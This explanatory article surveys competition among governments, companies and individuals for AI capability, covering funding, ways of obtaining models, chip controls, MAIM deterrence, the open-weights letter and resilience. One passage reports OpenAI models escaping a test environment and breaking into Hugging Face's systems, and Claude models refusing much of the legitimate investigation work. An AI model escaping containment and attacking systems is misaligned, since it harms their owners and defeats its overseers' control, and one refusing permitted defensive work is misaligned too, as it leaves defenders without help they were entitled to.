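# Competition for AI capability among governments, companies and individuals

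## Who competes for AI capability and how access to it spreads

Competition for AI capability is the effort by governments, companies and individuals to build, buy or otherwise obtain advanced artificial intelligence, usually while trying to stay ahead of others. They compete for general-purpose AI models, which learn from huge collections of text, images and computer code and can then write, program, do research and carry out long tasks on a computer. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and companies build them. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of innovation in the field, in a world that the United States and China dominate.

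A trained model is a file containing its parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Producing the file takes an enormous amount of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models, but copying it costs almost nothing. Far more people can therefore use a frontier model than could make one, and much of the politics of AI concerns who gets to use these models and how long they wait. The capability lag is the time a follower takes to reach a level of performance after a leader has reached it.

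### Governments, companies and individuals

Governments want security and growth. NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the White House's yearly account of federal computing research, lists global dominance in AI, economic competitiveness and national security as the aims of federal AI research. Most states cannot hope for dominance and instead pursue "AI sovereignty", which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compendium of data on the field, defines as a state's capacity to make its own decisions about the AI systems within its jurisdiction. States have very unequal means of pursuing these aims. By 2025 China had 85 AI supercomputers in public or mixed ownership, Europe and Central Asia had 44, North America had 41 and South Asia had two. Segal describes a group of middle powers, among them the European Union, India,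 Japan and the Gulf states, that hope to lead in one part of the supply chain, such as energy or chips, so that they depend less on the United States and China.

Companies want revenue and leadership of their field, and for developers of frontier models the two are hard to separate. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing shows that it took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). The company's plan rests on using AI to speed up its own AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as an admission that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A company that believes this has a commercial reason to fear being second.

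Individuals want different things from AI. A student may want a tutor, a hobbyist may want a model to take apart at home, and a criminal may want help with a fraud or a break-in. The practical measure for any of them is uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with the other tools they have. A swindler who could write the same letter with a template and a search engine gains little. A few individuals are in a different position because they control a laboratory. Anthropic's founders hold a special class of share that, on Mowshowitz's reading, lets them largely run the company as long as enough of them stay. Together with the employees, they can also overrule the trust that shares in the company's governance.

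Policy writers often use the term "non-state actor" for any company, group or person that is not a government. The term does not imply that the actor has attacked anyone, and it covers Google as well as a lone hacker.

### Who pays

Public money drove several of the technologies that earlier generations thought decisive. Segal gives the examples of nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo*, which draws on Reuters, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb at roughly $36 billion in today's money and that of the Apollo moon programme at $250–300 billion. It reports that investors, most of them private, have put nearly $1.6 trillion into AI since 2013. The comparison is loose, because the AI figure covers a decade of investment in a whole industry, while each government project had a single goal.

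The shift from government to private funding still changes who controls the technology. The US government funded and ran the atomic bomb project, and it decided who could learn the results. It also funded the early internet, but later let businesses take it over. In both cases, funding the work let the government choose whether to keep control. It doesn't have that choice over an AI model financed by a private company, though it can regulate the company, buy from it or try to take it over.

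To measure the gap, Segal compares federal spending on AI research outside defence with private investment. NITRD and Stanford HAI have since published newer figures for both. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) adds the government's purchases. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds the construction budgets of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

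| American spending | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI research outside defence | fiscal 2025 | about $3.3 billion | Segal |
| The same, as the White House requested it | fiscal 2026 | about $2.2 billion | NITRD, less the military's share |
| Federal AI contracts, money committed | September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | Denford and colleagues |
| Private investment in AI | 2024 | over $109 billion | Segal |
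| Private investment in AI | 2025 | $285.9 billion | Stanford HAI |
| Capital spending of five technology companies | 2026 | up to $828 billion | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

These sums can't be meaningfully added together because they measure different things. Capital spending, for example, includes warehouses and rocket facilities as well as data centres. But the gap between the public and private rows is too large for these differences to matter. Private investment was about 33 times the federal research figure in 2024 and about 87 times in 2025. Part of the gap is deliberate, since NITRD describes federal research as a complement to what industry already does. The cut requested for 2026 may also overstate the decline, because agencies tend to spend more than the White House proposes.

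The Defense Department accounts for 98.9 percent of the potential value of the federal contracts that Denford and colleagues counted, $91.8 billion if the government takes up every option. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its office for autonomous warfare, up from $225.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Most of that depended on Congress passing a separate budget bill, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The money is for drones and autonomous weapons rather than for training frontier models, but the request was larger than OpenAI's total spending in 2025. A rich state can therefore outspend a single laboratory, though the American government has mostly chosen to buy AI rather than build it.

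The claim that companies lead and states follow describes the United States better than China. The Chinese government announced a $138 billion state fund in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party sets long-term strategy and steers private companies towards it.

RAND's *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) describes four scenarios for who might control AI: American companies lead with little regulation, the US government takes over, China makes a surprise breakthrough, or governments and industry form an international consortium. Three years later, the American arrangement looks most like the first scenario, including the government buying what private firms have invented.

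### Five ways to obtain capability

A government, company or person that wants an advanced model can train, rent, download, distil or steal one. The costs range from nothing to tens of billions of dollars.

Very few organizations can afford to train a frontier model. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, about $19 billion of it on research and development, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI spent $34bn on AI last year, says Financial Times* (2026). Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of compute. These sums cover many experiments and several generations of models, so they overstate the cost of any single model, but a developer that stops spending soon falls behind the frontier. A developer that trains its own model has full control over it. It can keep the model closed, so that outsiders can use it only through the developer's or a partner's service, if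 at all. It can also restrict the release to selected users, or give some users access before others.

Most people who use a closed model rent access to it. OpenAI priced its first paid ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month in 2023, and software developers can instead pay by the amount of text that a model reads and writes. At $20 a month, 79 million people would have to subscribe for a year to cover OpenAI's research and development costs for 2025. A person with an ordinary income could not afford to train a frontier model but can afford to use one, because the developer spreads the cost over a very large number of customers.

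However, the renter never holds the parameters, and the provider can keep records of use, refuse requests, raise the price or close the account. States, like individuals, are exposed to this. Segal warns that companies could cut weaker countries off from models or compute in a dispute over taxes or content rules. The US armed forces are also customers and have used Anthropic's Claude to support operations in Iran.

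An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so its users don't depend on the developer for access. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model in January 2025, and its free app topped the download chart of Apple's US app store that year. Small models run on a laptop, but the largest need a server full of specialised chips, which users can buy or rent by the hour. Anyone with a copy of the model can retrain it for a new purpose, remove its safeguards and use it unobserved, and the developer can't recall it. The best closed models have generally been better than open-weight ones.

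Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, and it can cost very little. In March 2023 a group at Stanford University trained LLaMA, a small model from Meta, on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The resulting system, Alpaca, followed instructions much as the OpenAI model did and cost less than $600 to make. That figure excludes what Meta and OpenAI had spent training their own models, and Alpaca still made the mistakes typical of a small model. Distillation requires both a base model and access to a better one. Developers commonly forbid customers to train competing models this way, but queries made for that purpose look much like ordinary use.

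To steal a model, a thief needs only to copy the file containing its parameters. In an early leak, Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers, and about a week after the announcement somebody posted the parameters on a public forum. Taking a model from a well-defended laboratory would be much harder and might require the resources of an intelligence service or the help of an employee. The thief gets the model's full ability without the developer's rules, but still needs compute to run it. The stolen copy will also become outdated, and the thief doesn't get the staff, data and chips that will produce its successor.

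Followers can combine these routes. A company may download one model, distil a better one into it and then add its own training, which makes it hard to tell how much of the final model is the company's own work.

### Access, adoption and advantage

The spread of access is the growth in the number and kinds of people and organisations able to use a given capability. Adoption means putting a technology to productive use across an economy, an army or an organisation. Adoption is slower than gaining access, which can take only an afternoon, because it requires people to change how they work. Any US federal agency could buy AI services, for example, yet Denford and colleagues found AI contracts at only 28 of 441 agencies and concluded that the government as a whole was still experimenting. They may have missed some use, because they searched for contracts with "AI" or "artificial intelligence"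 in the description, and an agency can get AI inside ordinary office software.

A country that makes fewer AI breakthroughs may still adopt the technology more widely. The experts whom Pavel and colleagues consulted in 2023 thought China was unlikely to overtake the United States in breakthroughs but was well placed to build existing technology into its workplaces and weapons. The middle powers are also pursuing adoption, hoping that using AI throughout their economies will count for as much as inventing it. According to Chatham House, Ukraine's use of cheap commercial drones has persuaded many military planners that success in war depends on commercial technology as well as the arms industry.

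Strategic advantage is an edge in capability that lets its holder get its way against rivals, whether military, economic or political. For a government, it may mean better weapons, faster growth or the power to withhold something others need. For a company, it means customers, cheaper capital and quicker research. Segal raises the possibility that it also lets a company set technical and safety standards before any government does. A founder who controls a laboratory has a personal share in all of these advantages. An attacker needs only an edge over one victim's defences.

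Most users don't need to be ahead of anyone else. An AI tutor or translator is just as useful to them when their neighbours have one too. But a state's lead shrinks as others catch up, so wider access can benefit millions of people while setting back the government that was ahead. How long a lead can last is uncertain. Segal thinks the middle powers may never catch up if advanced models can speed up AI development and if development keeps requiring huge amounts of energy, compute and capital, but he treats both conditions as open questions.

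### Three views of what should follow

One view is that states should keep a lead in AI and deny their rivals the most advanced capability. An early article in Just Security expressed this view when it called for democracies to win "the race for AI supremacy". Another view is that capability should spread widely, so that more people benefit and no single government or company can dominate the rest. A third view is that the main problem is the power of the companies that control the models, because they can decide what everyone else, including governments, may do with them.

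## The case for keeping a lead and denying it to rivals

People who want democracies to stay ahead in AI start from the claim that it will bring great power. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes AI as "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so". Amodei asks the reader to imagine a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with ten million each working on military strategy, drones and weapons research. He argues that a nation with such a workforce could have an advantage over one three years behind it like that of Second World War Marines over medieval swordsmen. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and denies them to adversaries. He would like the whole world to join eventually, so withholding these is also meant to make staying outside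 unattractive.

### Chips, distillation and testing

In July 2026, reports suggested that American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. Anthropic published a statement in which Amodei answered the accusation and explained what he would withhold from China and why.

He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has. It could then use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people more deeply than any government has before. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most capable threat. To a lesser extent, he also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will not behave as their developers intend.

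The argument about China begins with the scaling laws, the observation that models improve as developers train them with more compute. China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so Amodei concludes that it can't build stronger models than the United States without American chips. Distillation partly makes up for the shortage because it needs far less compute, and he thinks it can bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones, but not level with them. He therefore argues that the United States should stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, pursue smugglers, and act against industrial-scale distillation.

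To deal with misuse, Amodei would require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would have to be global to be effective, so his programme depends on cooperation from China, whose government it is also meant to hold back. He thinks this may be possible because AI-designed biological weapons would threaten China too.

Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models as a category. He argues that a rule about what American businesses download would not affect a model that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services, which may be the most dangerous kind. The rule would also not stop terrorists or criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He regards open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He accepts that open models may be riskier than closed ones, since nobody can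 withdraw them after release, but he wants testing to determine whether they are, and whether his worry that biology favours attackers is justified.

Anthropic would gain commercially from restrictions on chips and distillation because they would weaken its competitors. That is a reason to check the argument's premises, but not to dismiss it. Even if the controls work as Amodei hopes, he describes a lead of a few months over a rival that distils, while his comparison with swordsmen assumes three years. His argument therefore depends on a short lead being able to grow.

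### How a short lead could become permanent

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the "dominance doctrine" as the belief that the first developer of sufficiently advanced AI will overpower everyone else. Its adherents expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines such an advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely.

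The usual explanation is that AI systems will take over AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion". They imagine one AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. The result could be superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

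Suppose one country reaches this tenfold speed three months before another. By the time the follower gets there, the leader has made 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace, which is close to Amodei's three-year gap. But the follower then speeds up too, and is still only three calendar months behind. For the lead to last, the leader must either keep accelerating faster than the follower or use those three months to stop it. Chip controls could slow the follower's acceleration, because a country with fewer chips can run fewer artificial researchers. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney describes the second approach, in which the leader interferes with its rivals' AI projects while it builds an economic and then a military advantage.

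Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. AI-designed cyberweapons or drones might let a state subdue its enemies while leaving their nuclear forces intact. A "strategic monopoly" would also neutralise those forces, perhaps with sensors that reveal submarines, a way to find every mobile launcher, or an effective missile defence.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone will reach the higher level. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, argues that a disarming first strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and that the attacker could not test them realistically beforehand. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or smuggle warheads into the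 attacker's country. Greater wealth would not solve the problem either, since North Korea's nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion even though the American economy is far larger.

Fearon argues convincingly that an AI lead would not let the United States or China conquer the other. His argument is much weaker for states without nuclear weapons, and he accepts that better targeting could help an attacker seize territory in some cases, such as a Chinese attack on Taiwan. It also doesn't answer Amodei's fear of repression. A government doesn't need the best model in the world to watch its own citizens, so a lead over China would not by itself prevent repression there.

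Leaders may act on their fears even if Fearon is right. Patell and Guest think it "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage is possible, but they warn that a government that expects a rival to gain one might start a war to prevent it.

### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

*Superintelligence Strategy* builds on that fear. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper rejects the proposal that the United States should run a new Manhattan Project to reach superintelligence first, because satellites would easily spot the site and China would not wait quietly for the project to succeed or go out of control.

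*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes instead that the great powers deter one another from attempting an AI monopoly. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival making a bid for dominance would begin by spying, then covertly sabotage the rival's training runs. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power systems and, as a last resort, bomb the site or threaten other targets. The paper argues that the great powers are already in this position because sabotage is relatively easy. To keep the position stable, it recommends that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them.

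Deterrence works poorly on terrorists, so the strategy's second part, nonproliferation, aims to keep dangerous capabilities from them. Governments would license sales of advanced chips, track where each one goes and require chips to report their location. Developers would guard their model weights well enough to stop a well-funded terrorist group, but not a superpower. The paper describes protection against a superpower as implausible, partly because it would drive away the many Chinese researchers in American laboratories. It also proposes seeking an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

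The third part is competitiveness. Hendrycks and colleagues want Western countries to make advanced chips at home, secure their supply of drone parts and admit more foreign AI scientists. They worry most about Taiwan, which makes the world's best AI chips. A Chinese invasion would cut off the West's supply, but it would hurt China less because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

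This strategy shares Amodei's interest in controlling chips, but he wants democracies well ahead of China, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to compete hard without seeking to be the only power with advanced AI. They expect rivals to attack any state that tries. If they are right, a growing American lead would become more valuable but also more dangerous to hold.

### How far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds

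Both arguments lean on the nuclear age, and the comparison works better for some features of AI than for others.

The largest AI sites are hard to hide because they are huge and give off so much heat that satellites can find them. But an observer can't tell from outside whether the chips are serving customers or training a new military model. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about a country's military forces. Inspectors of an AI model would probably need to see its algorithms, training data and how its owner uses it, which would expose commercial and military secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do the inspecting and report only whether a site complies, though they call this speculative.

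Like enriched uranium, chips are scarce, physical and very hard to make. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute that goes into a model and its scores on standard tests. However, a developer short of chips can still distil someone else's model, whereas nobody can build a nuclear weapon without fissile material.

The comparison fails because model weights can be copied. A thief who steals a bomb needs more material to make another, but a thief who steals a file of model weights can make as many copies as they want. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves liken released weights instead to a published recipe for a biological weapon. Chip controls can still limit how many copies a thief runs at once, but they can't take the file back.

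Denying AI to rivals does more harm than denying them nuclear technology because AI has wider civilian use. Nuclear technology is a small part of the economy, so governments could restrict it without much damage elsewhere. The same AI model may serve a hospital, a software company and an army. Withholding it from a rival also deprives that country's people of medical and economic benefits, and the exporter loses sales. Amodei uses a different comparison for regulation at home. For now he would treat models like aircraft, which must pass safety tests, though he thinks they may soon be more like weaponisable nuclear material.

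Ownership also differs. A president can order the armed forces to keep a warhead in its silo but has no such direct authority over a private company's research.

### Objections to sabotage as deterrence

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to show how the threat of retaliation deters a nuclear first strike. Let V be the value of victory, π the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the attacker's loss from launching the strike. Attacking is worthwhile only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D) / π. If D is 100 and I is 1, victory must be worth more than about 12 when the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, and more than 910 when the chance is 10 percent. A well-hidden arsenal lowers that chance, which makes it sensible to wait. The paper assumes that the loser of an AI race has no similar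 way to retaliate, since the winner will either dominate it or lose control of the AI and ruin both sides. If so, waiting is no longer safe, though Fearon's argument about surviving nuclear forces is a reason to doubt the assumption.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that MAIM was never meant to depend on retaliation. Under MAIM, a state would disable a threatening project before it succeeded, and the prospect of this could deter a rival even if nobody could prove who was responsible. Michael Mazarr of RAND objects to this reliance on acting first in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither side attacked the other during the Cold War because neither could gain by striking first, and that MAIM makes striking first a policy.

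Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* finds the proposed red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. Delaney notes that a country could enlarge its training runs gradually and never give its rival an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully autonomous AI research is a usable red line, and that threats can work without precise ones. They point out that no state has brought down the American power grid by cyberattack, even though nobody knows exactly what response that would provoke. Some object that autonomous research might produce superintelligence within weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years.

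That reply helps only if the rival can see the research. Mazarr doubts that intelligence would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and he and two colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that hidden projects and sudden breakthroughs raise the risk of war, but they argue that the race creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that inspections and agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. This is a fair answer, but it depends on inspections that rivals have not yet accepted.

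The threat of sabotage might also fail to deter anyone. Mazarr's RAND group argued that a state that gives up its project loses the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the sabotage would come in stages, and that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. Mazarr also thinks that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing is probably unnecessary, because cyberattacks and insiders could do enough damage.

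The two camps disagree about fortifying data centres. Under MAIM, a state that buries or fortifies its data centres looks as if it is preparing a bid for dominance. Mazarr wants the United States to harden and disperse its own so that no one is tempted to attack, and to promise not to strike Chinese projects first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise prefer resilience to either winning the race or slowing it. If progress is gradual and uneven, as Mazarr expects, no single moment justifies an attack, but resilience may not be enough if autonomous research brings a sudden leap.

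Delaney roughly estimates the chance of each step in the theory. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and the steps are not fully independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. Even so, they suggest that MAIM is more a possible outcome than a description of how states already behave.

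### When the leading project belongs to a company

Delaney acknowledges that he treats the United States as a single decision-maker even though private companies make many of the key decisions. He expects the government to take charge if China starts attacking data centres. Patell and Guest add that rivals may think the companies and the government are more closely tied than they are. For example, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of American state power.

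These points explain why China might hold Washington responsible for a company's work, but they don't show that Washington could stop that work. Hendrycks and Khoja say that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a rival's AI systems were designing their successors without human help. They also say that most frontier companies are planning for AI to do this. China's red line would therefore prohibit something that competing American companies plan to do. A threat to its data centres might frighten a company directly, but if it stopped alone, its domestic competitors could overtake it. The government would have to know what each company was doing and be able to halt them all.

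Companies can also make the rivalry worse without meaning to. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what advanced AI will do for its armed forces, because an insecure rival may believe the exaggeration. But companies that need investors have a strong incentive to promise a great deal, and they influence expectations more than the American government does. Companies may also resist paying for backup sites and stronger defences. Mueller describes China's AI industry as more centrally controlled than America's, so leaders in Beijing could order a project to stop in response to an American threat, but leaders in Washington might not be able to do the same if China threatened them.

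## The case for spreading capability widely

People who want AI capability to spread make two arguments that are easy to confuse. The argument for openness is that anyone should be able to download, study and change strong models, because wide access creates opportunity and lets more people find and fix dangers. The argument for adoption is that a country gains power from AI by using it throughout its economy and armed forces, whoever invented it. Someone can accept either argument and reject the other. A government might want every hospital and factory to use AI but prefer that they rent it from closed providers, and a supporter of open models might not mind which country comes out ahead.

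### The open-weights letter

On 24 July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia and 23 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. At the time, officials in Washington were reportedly considering the ban on Chinese models that Amodei opposed. A week earlier, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the release rattled investors, according to Fortune (2026).

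The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier-model prices for every task. A firm can use a small, cheap model for routine work and save an expensive one for hard problems. Many companies can offer the same open model, so they compete on hosting, chips and applications as well as on the model. Customers keep control of their data and can switch suppliers.

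The letter also argues for open models on safety grounds, which are usually cited as a reason to keep models closed. Outsiders can't tell when a closed model has failed or been breached, and if a whole economy depends on a few such models, each one is a single point of failure. Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability that they can inspect and adapt.

That same month, OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs the main public library of open models. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Hugging Face first asked Anthropic's Claude models to help investigate, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. Hugging Face then used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from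 the Chinese company Z.ai, to work out how the break-in happened. A ban on Chinese models would have denied it that tool. However, a closed provider could also meet this need by giving vetted defenders a version with fewer restrictions.

Openness doesn't remove single points of failure either. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026), which favours open models, cites Log4j, a small open-source logging tool. In 2021 a flaw in it put governments, banks and infrastructure around the world at risk. If thousands of firms build on one open-weight model, they share its weaknesses, and each has to install the fixes itself.

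### Who signed and what they stand to gain

Nvidia's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists the original signatories, who include Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face, the French developer Mistral and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Most of them would profit from cheap and plentiful models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Dell sells the servers and Microsoft rents out computing by the hour. Palantir and many start-ups build products on top of models, so models are an expense for them. The letter also defends distillation as a normal technique and calls for narrow legal remedies against unlawful copying, which suits any company that trains its models on the outputs of stronger ones.

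Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* said that no signatory sold access to a closed frontier model. That description fits Microsoft poorly, because its cloud service has long offered OpenAI's models. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies that did not sign and had the most to gain from a crackdown on open weights. A free model that is nearly as good as a paid one limits what these companies can charge.

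However, OpenAI and Google later signed the letter, as did Amazon and SpaceX. The software developer Simon Willison counted 235 signatories by early August (Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*). Anthropic is still not among them. Commercial interest therefore doesn't fully explain which companies signed. Google sells closed models but also releases an open-weight family called Gemma, and signing required little of the companies that joined late, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to release anything.

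The letter's signatories present openness as a way to extend American leadership. But an article in Fortune (2026) pointed out that China's president, Xi Jinping, was making much the same plea for openness, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had himself called Chinese open models "excellent". Open models bring influence to whichever country makes the models people download, and the signatories give no reason to expect that these will be American.

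### Resilience

The letter treats wide access as desirable. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that wide access is hard to prevent, so societies should prepare for it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they ask governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, rather than rely on keeping dangerous models from people who would misuse them.

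Advocates of spreading capability widely begin by arguing that nonproliferation is weak. AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium, because the techniques for building it are well known, and open-weight models and paid access keep the public at most a few months behind the frontier. Export controls on chips may help a country protect its lead, but they do much less to keep a capability away from criminals. To do that, a government would have to license new releases, restrict open models and limit what customers can do with closed ones. One discovery that made training much cheaper could then defeat this system, and a society that had relied on it would have few other defences.

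Kapoor and Narayanan call such measures extraordinary and identify them by three features: they act on anticipated harm, burden toolmakers rather than wrongdoers, and bypass ordinary lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. Their main precedent is encryption. The US government limited its export, proposed giving officials a way to read all encrypted messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

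Tools that automatically search software for security flaws are another precedent. They have outperformed humans for years and are free to download. Attackers could use them, but defenders gained more because they had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to build on this by paying people who report flaws and using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. They also recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. These defences work whether an attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or none at all.

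In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restate the position for a period of faster progress. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They also think that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, and they describe resilience as the most neglected defence. Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier label for their outlook, "normal technology", can mislead. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label does not mean that AI is unimportant.

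The argument's weak point is that resilience takes time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the early internet let 15-year-olds bring down major websites before defences improved, and that the federal government has done little to prepare for AI. An attacker can use a new model at once, whereas a hospital may need years to replace old software. Even a few months' delay is therefore useful, and they accept that testing before release could give defenders a head start. But they would object if a government secured a delay and didn't use it to strengthen defences.

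### Weights cannot be recalled

Developers can't recall open models after releasing them, as the letter's signatories concede, so resilience measures have to deal with every open model ever released. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they retrain it, and that standard tests often miss the change. Licence terms are also hard to enforce. Meta prohibited military use of its open models, yet Chinese military researchers allegedly used them.

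A developer that holds back a harmless model for six months deprives people of its use for that time but can still release it, whereas a developer that publishes a dangerous model can never correct the error. Özcan and colleagues therefore propose tiered release, in which developers open a model only once there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. Their proposal resembles Amodei's programme of tests and is compatible with most of the letter, which opposes prohibition rather than testing.

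The irreversibility of a release matters most for the first open model with a dangerous ability. If people can already download a comparable model, withholding another protects almost nobody. Careful release therefore works only if every developer able to build such a model takes the same care, and the number of those developers grows as training gets cheaper. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects that without intervention, open models on consumer hardware will eventually carry the risks that only frontier models carry today. If he is right, a policy that judges one release at a time can only postpone the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience for the same reason.

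### Why adoption may matter more than invention

This leaves open which countries gain from AI. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives the best-developed answer in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debated the book with him in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses across the economy and make other inventions more valuable. He argues that a country gains more from raising productivity in many industries at once than from monopoly profits in a new one, so the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely pulls ahead even if others invented it. An older theory holds that a country rises by dominating a new industry, or "leading sector", and collecting those profits. Spreading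 a technology widely can take decades and requires what Ding calls skill infrastructure, the schools, universities and training schemes that train large numbers of ordinary engineers to apply it, as well as a few brilliant researchers.

The rivalry between Japan and the United States illustrates the theory. By the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other fast-growing industries, and the leading-sector theory implied that Japan would overtake the United States. But the general-purpose technology of the period was the computer. American universities had made computer science a degree subject, so ordinary companies could hire people who knew how to put computers to use. In Japan, computers did less to change service industries, where much of a modern economy's work takes place. Even in America the benefits were slow to appear. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that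 the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The American boom came in the 1990s, and Japan's challenge faded.

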